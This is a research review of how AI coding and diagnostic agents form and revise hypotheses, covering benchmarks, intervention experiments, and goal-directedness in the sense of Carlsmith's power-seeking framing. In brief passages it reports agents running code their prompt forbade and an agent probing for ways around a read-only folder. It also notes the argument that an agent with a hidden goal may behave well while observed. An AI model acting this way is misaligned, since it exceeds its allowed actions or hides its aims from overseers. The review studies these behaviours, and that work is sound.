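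Opus lacked the signatures. To reject a hypothesis, an agent has to know what the hypothesis predicts, and without the code or a simulator, Opus had to estimate this from the description. Dan asked four models to write down their predictions before they saw any results. Only 14% to 18% of the predictions matched the simulator on every detail, even when numbers could be off by 10%. Giving the models their own predictions did not measurably improve their diagnoses.

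Dan also counts 37 of Opus's wrong answers as contradicting something Opus had observed. Opus may not have noticed these contradictions, because it did not have the simulator's prediction to compare with what it observed. In 19 of the 37 cases, the answer and the observation differed only in numbers, such as the time a mission took. In the other 18 they differed in kind. For instance, the answer implied that the robot should have finished a mission that it failed. A careful engineer might have caught some of those 18.

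When Opus could query the simulator for the results any hypothesis would produce, it named the right cause on all 94 tasks. This is good evidence that Opus can reject hypotheses when it has reliable predictions, but it is a fairly easy test of reasoning. When Dan gave models the full set of results and signatures in a table, they only had to find the matching row, and a simple text comparison also did this correctly every time.

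The prompt may also have lowered the scores on pairs, because it does not state that a cause can consist of two faults. On the 50 pairs, Opus named just one of the two faults 16 times, which this omission could explain. It named neither fault 14 times, which the omission explains less easily. The list of possible causes includes pairs, and Opus named every pair correctly with the simulator tool, apparently under the same instructions. The prompt is therefore unlikely to account for the whole gap, though it may have influenced Opus when the evidence seemed ambiguous. Rerunning the test with a sentence about double faults added to the prompt would help settle this.

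The scoring is also strict, counting an answer as wrong if it names both faults but adds another hypothesis. Opus gave such answers in another 7 cases, so it named both faults in 17 of the 50 cases.

Agents that repair software can usually check their predictions better, because they can read the code or change it and run it. In a separate part of the study, agents could see and edit the faulty code, but passing tests still did not ensure a complete diagnosis. Opus's repairs passed every hidden test on 49 of the 50 pairs, but only 17 of these repairs removed both faults. In the other 32, the remaining fault caused no hidden test to fail once the other fault was gone. Of these 32 remaining faults, 18 were settings whose correct value the documentation did not give, so leaving them in place does not necessarily mean that Opus missed a cause it could have found.

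### Settling on a cause too early

Studies of cloud failures look more directly at premature commitment, in which an agent settles on one cause before seriously considering others. This is related to the false premises that caused many failures in terminal tasks, but here the premise is the diagnosis itself.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six open models diagnose faults in two cloud applications from alerts and a map of the system. GPT-5 then labeled 3,073 of the runs using a list of 16 kinds of reasoning failure. One label, "anchoring bias", means that the model fixes on one hypothesis too soon and neglects others. Another, "failure to update belief", means that it keeps a claim after later evidence contradicts it. Few other labels in the literature directly describe a missing revision.

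A run with either label was at least 45% less likely to contain a correct diagnosis than a run without that label. The labels seem fairly reliable, since a check of 30 runs by two of the authors gave a kappa of 0.92. But difficult cases could cause both the anchoring and the wrong answer. A judge may also more readily call a commitment premature when the diagnosis looks wrong, because an agent that quickly settles on the right cause seems efficient.

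The models were also weak by current standards, ranging from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Command R+ with 104 billion. On the harder application, the best model's first three guesses included the correct component and fault type in only 9% of cases. The study is more useful for its definitions than for estimating how often current agents commit too early.

An agent can also stop investigating too soon and still name the right cause. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 754 cloud failures so that different agents could investigate the same evidence. For each failure, it lists the facts an agent would need to confirm the cause, allowing for different ways to find them. In one case, a service sends requests only to programs with a certain label, and the intended programs lack it. To confirm this, an agent has to see both the label the service requires and the labels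 the programs have. An agent that checks only the first might still guess the cause correctly.

GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without all the necessary evidence in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other, more than two fifths of its correct answers on each. The researchers examined 100 such runs from three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, the agent's evidence could not rule out other causes. In the remaining 5, the agent had found valid evidence that the researchers' list did not include.

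Stopping at an error message is often reasonable, since some messages are almost enough to identify the fault. But when two faults produce the same message, an agent that stops there won't find evidence that would change its diagnosis.

But more evidence does not always help. Qwen3-14B, a smaller and older model than GPT-5, collected all the necessary facts but still gave the wrong diagnosis in 21.7% of cases on the first application and 18.1% on the second, compared with 3.9% and 1.5% for GPT-5. Asking an agent to investigate further before it answers might therefore help a model like GPT-5 confirm its diagnosis, but a model like Qwen3-14B would often still draw the wrong conclusion.

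## Experiments that change the run

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing runs that agents produced without intervention, so a stronger model or an easier task could explain both the behavior and the success. Researchers can rule out such explanations by keeping the task, model and scaffold the same and changing one thing, such as a mistaken thought or the agent's access to tests.

They still need a comparison group, because an agent that attempts the same task twice will often make different choices. If researchers change step k of a run, the effect of the change on success is:

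effect = P(success | changed step k) − P(success | original step k)

Both probabilities assume the same steps before k. To estimate the second, researchers have to resume the original run several times. Suppose an agent failed a task once but would solve it in 40% of attempts. If researchers change a step and the agent then succeeds, it might well have succeeded on a second attempt without the change.

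### Replacing the mistaken step

In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) tested whether correcting one step could rescue a failed run. They collected 102 failed runs by SWE-agent, OpenHands and two other agents, and two annotators marked the earliest decisive error in each. The annotators marked a step only if the agent settled on a wrong direction there, not if it was considering several causes, even if some were wrong. The mark can therefore show when an agent committed to a mistaken hypothesis.

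For 30 randomly chosen runs, the annotators then wrote a replacement for the marked step. They could supply a correct diagnosis or plan if the reasoning was wrong, or a correct edit if the code was wrong. They kept the earlier steps and did not consult the gold patch. The agent resumed from the corrected step and solved the task in all 30 runs.

Agents can therefore usually finish a repair once someone has corrected the mistake. But the result does not show how much the original step reduced the chance of success, because the description of the check mentions no runs resumed without a correction. Shen and colleagues did make this comparison, and found no drop in the chance of success at most of the steps they tested. Both results can be true, because a correction gives the agent new information and could help a run succeed whether or not the original step had greatly reduced its chances.

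The corrections may also have contained more information than an agent could have worked out at that point. The benchmark includes the test code and error messages for each run, so the annotators probably knew what was wrong with the patch. The team also kept only runs that failed exactly one test, and some of these may have been close to success. The total of 30 combines corrected diagnoses and corrected edits, so it is unclear how often a correct diagnosis alone was enough.

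Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, gave SWE-agent correct information at the start of a run instead. They tested five kinds of information separately, told the agent to trust what it received, and compared the results with runs that had no help. On SWE-bench-Live and SWE-Bench Pro, the order from most to least helpful was:

1. the tests that reproduce the problem
2. the chain of function calls leading to the problem and, about equally, the functions that the correct fix uses
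3. the places to edit
4. the existing tests that must still pass

On SWE-bench Verified, knowing where to edit ranked second. It ranked lower on the two harder benchmarks, which suggests that agents there often need more than the right location. The reproduction tests had an advantage, though, because they were the benchmark's hidden tests. The agent could learn from them exactly what behavior the patch had to produce, and could keep editing until they passed. In a follow-up, a stronger model found the five kinds of information by itself and passed them to a weaker one. They ranked in the same order, so the ranking probably does not depend entirely on access to the hidden tests.

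### Warning an agent that repeats itself

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that updates the Graphectory graph while SWE-agent is working. It looks for three problems:

- The agent skips a phase, for example by editing before it has located the fault.
- The agent repeats the same cycle of actions.
- The agent stays in one phase too long, for example by taking at least five steps to explore the code without an edit.

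When the agent skips a phase or repeats a cycle, the monitor removes the agent's latest thought, action and result from the record and sends a warning. The warning about cycles prompts the agent to summarize what is failing and choose "one decisive next step". If the agent has stayed in one phase too long, the monitor keeps the latest step and adds advice.

The team chose tasks on which SWE-agent had shown such problems, ran it three more times on each, and kept the 86 tasks where the problems returned in at least two of those runs. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

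| Model | Tasks | Solved without the monitor | Solved with it | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 6 (35.3%) | 38.1 → 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 2 (8.7%) | 5 (21.7%) | 41.4 → 28.3 |
| Devstral-Small | 46 | 5 (10.9%) | 8 (17.8%) | 99.5 → 39.6 |

Liu and colleagues report improvements of 6.9% to 23.5%. These are absolute differences in percentage points, so DeepSeek-R1's solve rate actually tripled. In total, the agents solved ten more tasks with the monitor. (The figure of 17.8% fits 8 out of 45, so one Devstral run seems to be missing.)

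The comparison favors the monitor, because a task counted as solved without it only if the agent succeeded in all of the two or three runs that showed the problem. With the monitor, each task was apparently run only once, judging by the percentages. An agent with a one-in-three chance of solving a task would succeed in two independent runs 11% of the time, but in a single run 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's results are very close to these figures, which assume that the monitor has no effect. The bias is probably smaller than this calculation implies, because some tasks are much easier than others. Comparing single runs with and without the monitor would show how much of the gain comes from the monitor.

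The monitor also reduced repeated cycles from 100% of runs to less than 9% for every model. Part of this drop is automatic, because the monitor deletes the step that completes a cycle. The shorter runs are better evidence that agents stopped retrying, particularly Devstral-Small's runs, which shrank by 60%. The warnings contain no information about the bug, so where they helped, the agent must have had a better option. Liu and colleagues did not check whether that option was a new diagnosis or only a different edit.

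### Agents that spoil a correct edit

An agent can also fail because it abandons good work. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 runs with the gold patches. For the five stronger models in SWE-agent, 65% to 69% of failed runs on SWE-bench Verified edited at least half of the right functions but produced a wrong patch. Across all seven models, there were 914 such failures.

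The researchers call a run a "coherence collapse" when the agent reaches the right code and then abandons or breaks its own progress. These runs make up 39.7% of the 914 failures and take two forms. In 266 runs, the agent tried to edit the right file at least three times, but the final patch contained none of those edits. In the other 97, the agent made an edit that resembled the gold patch but later overwrote or damaged that edit.

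In five of the 97 runs, the agent at some point made an edit identical to the gold patch. Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on these edits, and all passed. A copy of the gold patch should pass, so the result shows only that the agent once had the right fix, though Kim and colleagues present it as proof that saving good edits can rescue a run. To save such an edit, a program would have to recognize it without seeing the gold patch. Kim and colleagues suggest keeping an edit that passes the project's existing tests, but those tests often pass on the faulty code too, so this rule could also keep wrong edits.

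In some of these runs, the agent may have made a bad revision by giving up a correct diagnosis. In others, it may have kept the diagnosis but broken the fix while tidying the code. The study tracks where agents edit, so its data can't distinguish these cases. The share of runs with a damaged near-correct edit was about the same for short and long runs, which is evidence against the idea that agents lose good edits because their records become too long. Repeated failed editing, however, became more common as runs got longer.

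In the team's larger experiment, GPT-5 attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent. Whenever it opened a file that the gold patch changes, a message confirmed that the file was relevant. This feedback about location raised the solve rate from 66.0% to 70.6%, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Such messages require the gold patch, so the researchers also tried a version that could work in practice. This version confirmed a file if at least three of six other models had opened it on the same task. With these messages, GPT-5's solve rate was 69.0%. It solved 39 tasks that it had failed without them and failed 24 that it had solved, but a net gain of 15 tasks could plausibly arise by chance (p = 0.08). Only 52.4% of the confirmed files were in the gold patch, so some messages may have misled GPT-5. Many of the changes could also be random, as in the earlier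 experiment on test-writing prompts.

Even the fully accurate messages prevented fewer than one in seven of GPT-5's failures. This fits the finding that most failures occur after the agent has reached the right code. Neither experiment tested the remedy that the diagnosis most directly suggests, which is to save edits during a run and restore an earlier version if the agent later spoils it.

### Requiring explicit hypotheses

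If agents fail because they do not reason carefully about causes, it might help to make them state and test hypotheses. AutoSD, the 2023 tool described earlier, does this. Its developers compared it with asking the same ChatGPT model directly for a fix:

| Set of bugs | Correct repairs with AutoSD | Correct repairs when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| 200 artificial bugs in short Python functions | 187 | 177 |
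| Defects4J 1.2 (real Java bugs) | 76 | 87 |
| Defects4J 2.0 (real Java bugs) | 113 | 110 |

Stating hypotheses did not clearly raise or lower scores. AutoSD was built mainly to produce explanations that developers could follow, and its creators took the similar scores as a sign that the explanations did little to reduce performance.

An ablation of AutoSD tested what real debugger output contributes. On the artificial bugs, the model still formed hypotheses but invented the debugger's output instead of running the experiment. The share of attempts that produced a patch passing the tests fell from 73% to 63%. With real output, a patch was 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass if the model had declared the debugging finished, but with invented output it was 11 points less likely. So real evidence helped the model, and its judgment that it had found the bug was useful only when it had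 that evidence. The bugs were small, the model was old, and AutoSD was given the faulty function, so it didn't have to search a project for it.

Samir and Rahman (2026), in *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition*, built CogniGent, a system that considers several possible causes of a bug at once. It first narrows a Java project down to about ten suspicious pieces of code and writes a hypothesis for each. A separate agent then investigates each of the more plausible hypotheses by following function calls through the code. Another agent judges how well the code supports each hypothesis, and CogniGent ranks the suspicious pieces of code. It tests hypotheses only by reading code and never runs the program.

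Samir and Rahman removed one part at a time and measured the ranking on 591 bug reports. Their measure, mean average precision, is higher when the faulty files or functions come nearer the top of the list:

| Version | Ranking of files | Ranking of functions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.407 | 0.226 |
| Without hypotheses | 0.379 | 0.195 |
| Without investigation | 0.360 | 0.183 |
| Without the initial filter | 0.364 | 0.189 |
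| Without the final judge | 0.392 | 0.216 |

Removing the hypotheses lowered both scores, but so did removing the filter, which only discards unlikely code. The hypothesis step also uses a more powerful model than the filter and selects which suspects to investigate, so removing it takes away that extra computation and selection as well as the hypotheses.

*SWE-Doctor* (2026) includes a similar ablation of a bug-repair system. One stage writes several tests that reproduce different aspects of the bug, and another uses those tests to diagnose the bug while the program runs. Removing either stage lowered GPT-5.4-mini's solve rate on SWE-Bench Pro by 8 to 10 percentage points. But the experiment covered only 50 tasks, so the drop was four or five tasks.

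None of these ablations separates the value of a hypothesis from the value of extra computation. AutoSD's comes closest because the model writes a hypothesis, a prediction and a result in both versions, but it measures the value of real evidence, not of the hypothesis. Researchers could measure the hypothesis's value by comparing CogniGent with a version that examines the same code with the same number of model calls but doesn't name a cause first.

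### Taking test results away

An agent that cannot run code has no failed tests to prompt a revision. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents depend on test results. Three agents attempted 200 SWE-bench tasks under five sets of rules, ranging from unlimited code execution to none. Under the strictest rules, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the project's required packages were missing, so any attempt would fail, though simple Python commands still worked.

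Ludwig and colleagues made a similar comparison in OpenHands, using all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and averaging three runs. Their results are quite different:

| Model and scaffold | Solved when running code | Solved without running code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 64% | 63% | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in OpenCode | 10% | 10% | about 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands | 80.2% | 69.5% | −10.7 |
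| Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands | 71.3% | 56.9% | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands | 69.6% | 59.4% | −10.2 |
| SWE-Hero-32B in OpenHands | 62.2% | 57.7% | −4.5 |

The first two rows are from Lin and colleagues. Their third agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, also lost very little. The average loss for Codex and Claude Code was 1.25 points, which is not statistically significant. With 200 tasks per agent, the experiment could have missed a real loss of a few points, but probably not a ten-point loss.

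The two teams used different models, and memorization may explain part of the gap. An agent that has memorized a fix doesn't need to test it, and GPT-5.2 is known to have memorized some fixes from SWE-bench Verified. Lin and colleagues answer this objection with results from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose training ended before SWE-bench Verified was released. But the bugs and fixes were public before the benchmark was, so they could still have been in the model's training data. The model also solves only 10% of tasks, so its solve rate could not fall much.

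The rules also differed. Ludwig and colleagues rewrote the OpenHands prompt to leave out testing, and working that way may be unfamiliar to most models. Performance fell least for SWE-Hero-32B, which they had trained partly on runs without code execution. Some of the other models' drop may therefore come from this unfamiliarity.

In both studies, agents solved most of their tasks without seeing a test result. Even the OpenHands models, when they couldn't run code, solved 80% to 93% as many tasks as when they could. In these cases, the agent must have found a good enough diagnosis by reading, or remembered the fix. It can't have needed to revise a diagnosis after a failed test, though it could still have changed its mind because of something it read.

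Lin and colleagues also looked at why running code helped so little. Claude Code edited at least one of the right files more than 95% of the time under either rule. Claude Code and Codex made only one edit in 54% to 66% of their runs. When these two agents failed, their patches had passed the agents' own checks in 81% to 100% of cases, so the checks gave them no reason to reconsider.

Only 11% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's failed patches had passed its own checks, so it usually had evidence that something was wrong. It retried more often than the other agents, but unlimited testing did not raise its solve rate. It did best when allowed a single test run, perhaps because output from additional runs filled its limited context window.

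In the milder experiment by Chen and colleagues, prompts only discouraged agents from writing new test files. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 9 fewer tasks out of 500, a small loss that, like Kimi K2 Thinking's, could be due to chance. Kimi K2 Thinking read 49% less text and DeepSeek V3.2 read 33% less. The researchers propose studying next which test outputs lead an agent to change its diagnosis or its next edit, a question that comparing solve rates cannot answer.

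### Giving the agent better or worse tests

Agents might gain little from tests either because they cannot use the results or because the tests are poor. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by keeping the repairing agent the same and changing who wrote its test.

One agent reads the bug report and writes a test. A program checks that the test fails on the old code, then locks it. A second agent writes a patch, sees the result of the locked test and can revise the patch up to five times. It may also submit a patch that still fails, if it thinks the test is wrong. The repairing agent used the model Qwen-3.5-35B, and each solve rate is an average of three runs on SWE-bench Verified:

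| Source of the test | Tests that fail on the old code and pass on the gold patch | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No test, first patch only | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| The Qwen model after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | All, by design | 69.4% |

The row without a test is not a perfectly fair comparison, since the agent had no chance to revise its patch. But in all the other rows the agent was allowed the same number of revisions, and the solve rate still ranged from 57.3% to 69.4%. Agents therefore respond to test results, and whether this helps depends heavily on the test.

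The fall to 57.3% probably means that the agent sometimes replaced a correct patch because a faulty test rejected it, even though it could have ignored the test. An agent that revises its patch whenever a test fails would appear from its trajectory to respond to evidence, but it would do worse than one that judged whether the test was right.

An agent can respond usefully to a failed test without changing its diagnosis. On the task django-14765, the agent's first patch checked the type of a value but skipped the check if the value was an empty list. A test exposed this, and the agent changed the condition to cover empty lists. It could have been correcting an oversight in its code while understanding the bug as it had before.

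Good tests are harder to write for harder tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its solve rate only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the hidden tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test covers too little of what a Pro task requires. This helps explain why Lin and colleagues found so little benefit from running code. Their agents mostly had to choose or write their own tests, and most of the failed patches from the two stronger agents passed those tests.

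### Supplying each hypothesis's predictions

A good test is useful only if the agent knows what result each hypothesis predicts. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, studied this step in simulated gene networks instead of code. Each simulated organism has 20 genes, three external signals, three visible traits and a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent can raise, lower or block the activity of genes and see how the traits change. It must then name the fault and propose a change that restores the healthy traits.

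In 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored the traits every time but correctly diagnosed the fault in only 55% of cases. A change to one gene can compensate for a fault in another, just as a software patch can hide a symptom.

Because the researchers could simulate every candidate fault, they knew which experiments would separate the true fault from the other candidates. The seven models chose such experiments only slightly more often than random selection would have (24.1% against 19.2%). They ran at least one in 91% of the relevant sessions, but diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions. In one session, three experiments in a row counted against a gene, and the agent still blamed it 14 experiments later.

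To find the reason, Gogleva and colleagues took the records of 43 real sessions, stopped each one just before the diagnosis, and gave all the models the same records with different amounts of help:

| What the model received | Share of correct answers, by model |
|---|---|
| The full record, two possible causes, and what each cause predicts for every experiment | 0.88–1.00 |
| The full record and the two possible causes | 0.51–0.74 |
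| The full record only | 0.37–0.77 |

The models could find the decisive experiment in a long record when they were given the predictions, but without them the weakest did no better than guessing between the two causes. In a simpler test with a single result, the models also had to keep or replace a hypothesis they had been given. Six of the seven were almost always right when the result clearly favored one cause. The exception, DeepSeek V3, replaced 94% of the hypotheses that the result contradicted but kept only 74% of those it supported.

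The models were much worse at recognizing uninformative results. When two causes predicted almost the same outcome, the models called the result uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually picked the cause whose prediction was slightly closer to the result, and in 5 to 13 of 43 cases they changed a hypothesis without good reason.

Gogleva and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty working out what competing hypotheses predict. Missing information may also contribute. The supplied predictions came from a simulator that includes the connections between the genes, while a model with only the record must infer those connections from the experiments. Some records may not contain enough information to do so, in which case even perfect reasoning would not match the results obtained with the supplied predictions.

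The finding fits Dan's experiment with simulated robots, in which Claude Opus 5.5 diagnosed every fault once it could use a simulator to find out what each hypothesis predicted. Debugging also requires these predictions. In the missing-order bug, the noon order helps an agent only if the agent can work out what each hypothesis predicts for that order.

But software agents can usually check their predictions against the code, which the gene experiments deliberately prevented. Models have also seen a lot of code in training, whereas the genes had invented names. The weakness is therefore more likely to appear in debugging when the agent cannot easily run the relevant code, such as when a failure involves several computers or depends on timing.

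Researchers could test this directly by repeating the design with bugs. They could stop each run after a test whose result distinguishes between two possible causes, then give the agent both causes. In half of the runs, they would also give it the output expected from each cause. If these predictions made little difference, the agent could probably work them out from the code, and something else would explain why it fails to revise its hypotheses.

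## What the evidence shows about goal-directed planning

Agents sometimes choose and use tests that can distinguish between competing hypotheses, and they do it better when someone gives them each hypothesis's predictions. Whether this is goal-directed planning depends on how planning is defined.

### The agentic planning condition

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) says a system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. For example, someone who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it has some idea of which actions lead to which outcomes, and picks actions whose outcomes they rate highly.

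A system counts as an agentic planner only if it plans in order to select actions that promote its objectives. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify unless it writes the plan for that purpose. The plan that Terminus 2 requires at every step is therefore not evidence of agentic planning on its own. An agentic planner doesn't need an explicit formula for its objective, and it doesn't need to plan all the time or keep any objective after a task ends. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, qualifies, while a thermostat does not.

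Carlsmith requires only that a system do something close enough to planning, by whatever algorithm, that an observer can predict its behavior by treating it as a planner. This condition is partly testable for coding agents. If treating an agent as a planner predicts its actions in an unfamiliar situation better than assuming it follows a routine, that is evidence that it meets the condition.

A trajectory could bear on four parts of the condition, though each kind of evidence also has a duller explanation:

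| Part of the condition | What a trajectory might contain | Duller explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A persistent objective | The agent repairs a broken environment, then returns to the bug | The task description stays in the model's input throughout |
| A model of the code that yields predictions | The agent correctly states what a test will show before running it | The model remembers the fix |
| Steps chosen for later use | The agent writes a script at step 5 that it needs at step 13 | The prompt recommends such a script |
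| Plans that change when predictions fail | After a surprising result, the agent drops the edits that depended on its old hypothesis | The model has a trained habit of opening a new file after a failure |

A run with all four parts would be much harder to explain away. In the missing-order bug, for example, the agent might write that the noon order will be missing if the month's limit is at fault. After seeing the order appear, it would cancel its planned change to `report.py` and print the stored time instead. But most trajectories contain few explicit predictions, so researchers usually have evidence of at most the other three parts.

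### Three readings of the same behavior

Some researchers describe coding agents as planners. Yang and colleagues write in the Kimi-Dev paper that these agents "iteratively plan, act, and reflect", like human developers working on complex bugs. If so, agents that read widely before editing do it because they expect to need the information. This view would be less plausible if an agent kept taking a step after it had become useless, or if changing what a step achieved didn't affect whether the agent took it.

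Other researchers think that agents follow a routine and react to the latest output. *ANTE* says this most explicitly, stating that most coding agents "never look ahead". Mehtiyev and Assunção also lean this way, concluding that each agent has its own strategy and does not adapt it to the task.

If strong agents follow a routine, it probably comes mainly from training. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that prompts affect an agent's tactics less when the model is stronger. They also found that agents with the same model agreed far more often on which tasks they solved than agents with the same scaffold did. The Kimi-Dev experiments show how training could produce such a routine. Yang and colleagues first taught a model to find files, write fixes and write tests as separate exercises that each took a single response. They then trained it on about 5,000 recorded agent runs, and it solved 48.6% of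 the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as an agent. A sequence that looks like one plan could therefore be several separately learned skills in a familiar order. But a routine learned in training could still involve planning, because people also have to learn to plan.

The best evidence that an agent isn't just following a routine would be that it changes its usual order of steps before anything goes wrong. For example, a bug might appear only on hardware the agent doesn't have. If the agent skips the reproduction script and explains that the script couldn't trigger the bug on its machine, it isn't just reacting to its last output.

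A third position is that behavior alone cannot show whether an agent is pursuing a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent with a goal may fail because it lacks the ability to reach it, and that an agent with a hidden goal may behave well when this serves the goal. They recommend also examining the model's internal activity. Carlsmith makes the related point that text-generating models might plan without showing it in their outputs. This position would be much weaker if behavioral experiments regularly gave the same results as studies of the model's internals.

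Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more skeptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from an agent's behavior or from its internals. Their argument would be weaker if several independent measures agreed about an agent and correctly predicted what it did in new settings.

An agent may also plan on some tasks and follow a routine on others, so the evidence may support different descriptions of different runs.

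### Persisting with a wrong cause

Agents often keep a wrong diagnosis, but this does not show that they fail to plan. A planner chooses actions according to its beliefs, so false beliefs lead to bad plans. An agent that believes the month's limit is too early has a reason to move it. Its mistake may lie in how it formed or updated that belief, not in how it chose the action.

Arghal and colleagues tried to separate the two in a simpler setting. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, had to cross a grid with walls to a goal square. It received the whole grid as text and made one move at a time. They trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a model's internal activity, to reconstruct what the model represented at each square. Averaged over five grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one.

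That suggests that many of the errors were sensible moves based on a false map, but the evidence is not strong. A random wrong move would sometimes be optimal on an inaccurate map too, so the 57.9% needs a comparison with chance. The real map also predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did (86.9% against 82.5%), the opposite of what we would expect if the agent were acting on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe, which had to pick one square for the goal even when the model's representation was blurred. When the probe could pick several squares, the reconstructed map predicted the moves better than the real one, but more moves also counted as optimal. In a further test, altering the model's internal activity changed the agent's choices only when the researchers altered all layers at once. The agent may therefore not have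 used the reconstructed map to choose its moves.

A simpler reason not to equate persistence with a lack of planning is that people, who are Carlsmith's model of agentic planners, also get stuck on wrong causes when they debug. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) asked 20 participants from a graduate course, many of them working developers, to fix three programs of fewer than 50 lines each. The participants wrote down their hypotheses in three stages, first when they could only watch the program run, then when they could read its code, and finally when they could edit and run it.

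Participants produced a median of two hypotheses per defect over all three stages, and only 39% of the hypotheses were correct. Those who had the right one by the second stage were about five times as likely to succeed. An early correct diagnosis seems to matter a great deal for agents too.

In a preliminary study, the same researchers watched three developers who streamed their work online. One suspected that an asynchronous function was stopping a dialog box from responding properly. He changed the code to fix this, but the problem remained. He then kept altering a return value and adding print statements, and gave up after half an hour. The real cause seems to have been a missing function call. An annotator who found the same sequence in an agent's trajectory would probably label most of it as varied retries.

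Alaboudi and LaToza also tested two kinds of help. Some participants received two possible causes, one right and one wrong, and were six times as likely to fix the defect. Others received two possible locations, which made no significant difference. Agents may benefit more from locations, since confirming the relevant files raised GPT-5's solve rate by a few points in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But GPT-5 was searching whole projects, and the right place is much easier to find in a 50-line program.

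*Studying the Advancement in Debugging Practice of Professional Software Developers* (Perscheid, Siegmund and colleagues, 2017) summarizes a 1985 study by Vessey in which experts readily changed tactics, while novices often kept to their first tactic and hypothesis even when neither was useful. Both groups presumably had the same goal, so the difference lay in skill.

Evidence from human developers also complicates the contrast between planning and routine, because a developer can choose a routine deliberately. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* followed 12 professionals through 17 tasks. They generally reproduced the bug, worked to understand it, wrote a fix and checked it, much as the scaffolds' prompts recommend. They spent 57% of their time on understanding and 13% on the fix, and in 9 of the 17 tasks they went back to rethink the problem after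 testing their first fix. One developer had several suspicions about why a form failed to fill itself in, but set them aside and worked down from the interface to the server to avoid jumping to conclusions.

This shows only that poor revision is a bad test of whether a system plans. It isn't evidence that agents do plan, because a system with no plan could also stick with a wrong hypothesis about the cause.

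### Reaching the same end by another route

Flexible recovery is a better test of planning. If an obstacle blocks the agent's usual route and it reaches the same goal another way, a fixed order of steps cannot explain its success. Most successful runs in the study by Zhao and colleagues included a recovery from an error. But recovery can also be a habit learned in training, so the most informative obstacles are those the model is unlikely to have met there.

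An agent can recover well from obstacles without revising its hypotheses well. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, kept looking for ways around the read-only source folder when it already had enough evidence that it needed outside help. It pursued its objective flexibly but was wrong about whether it could succeed. An observer who looked only for changes in its diagnosis would miss how goal-directed the run was.

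Arghal and colleagues ran a more controlled test, in which they kept a step available but removed its purpose. When a locked door blocked the path, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, with few wasted moves. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. The agent usually fetched the key only when it was useful, but sometimes went for it for no apparent reason. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

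Coding agents could show the same mixture. In 35% of the runs that Ludwig and colleagues collected without a working environment, the model tried to run code even though the prompt forbade it. This looks like habit, although an agent might reasonably want to check whether the restriction was real. Researchers could follow the key experiment more closely by giving agents pairs of bugs that differ only in whether a reproduction script could reveal anything. An agent that plans should write far fewer scripts for the bugs where a script would reveal nothing.

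### Measuring goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares an agent's actual result with the result it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

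A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak agent can therefore score 1 on a task it performs badly.

In one task, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. A separate task tests how accurately the model can measure single blocks, and a simulation then estimates how tall its towers would be with that accuracy. Suppose random choices give towers of 15.0 cm on average, full use of the model's ability would give 17.4 cm, and its actual towers average 16.2 cm. The score is the fraction of the possible gain over random choice that the model achieves, which here would be (16.2 − 15.0) / (17.4 − 15.0), or 0.5.

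Most of the eight models scored below 1, the score for full goal-directedness, especially on tasks that required gathering information. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat. The scores are a poor guide to current agents because the models date from early 2025 or before and the team excluded reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses.

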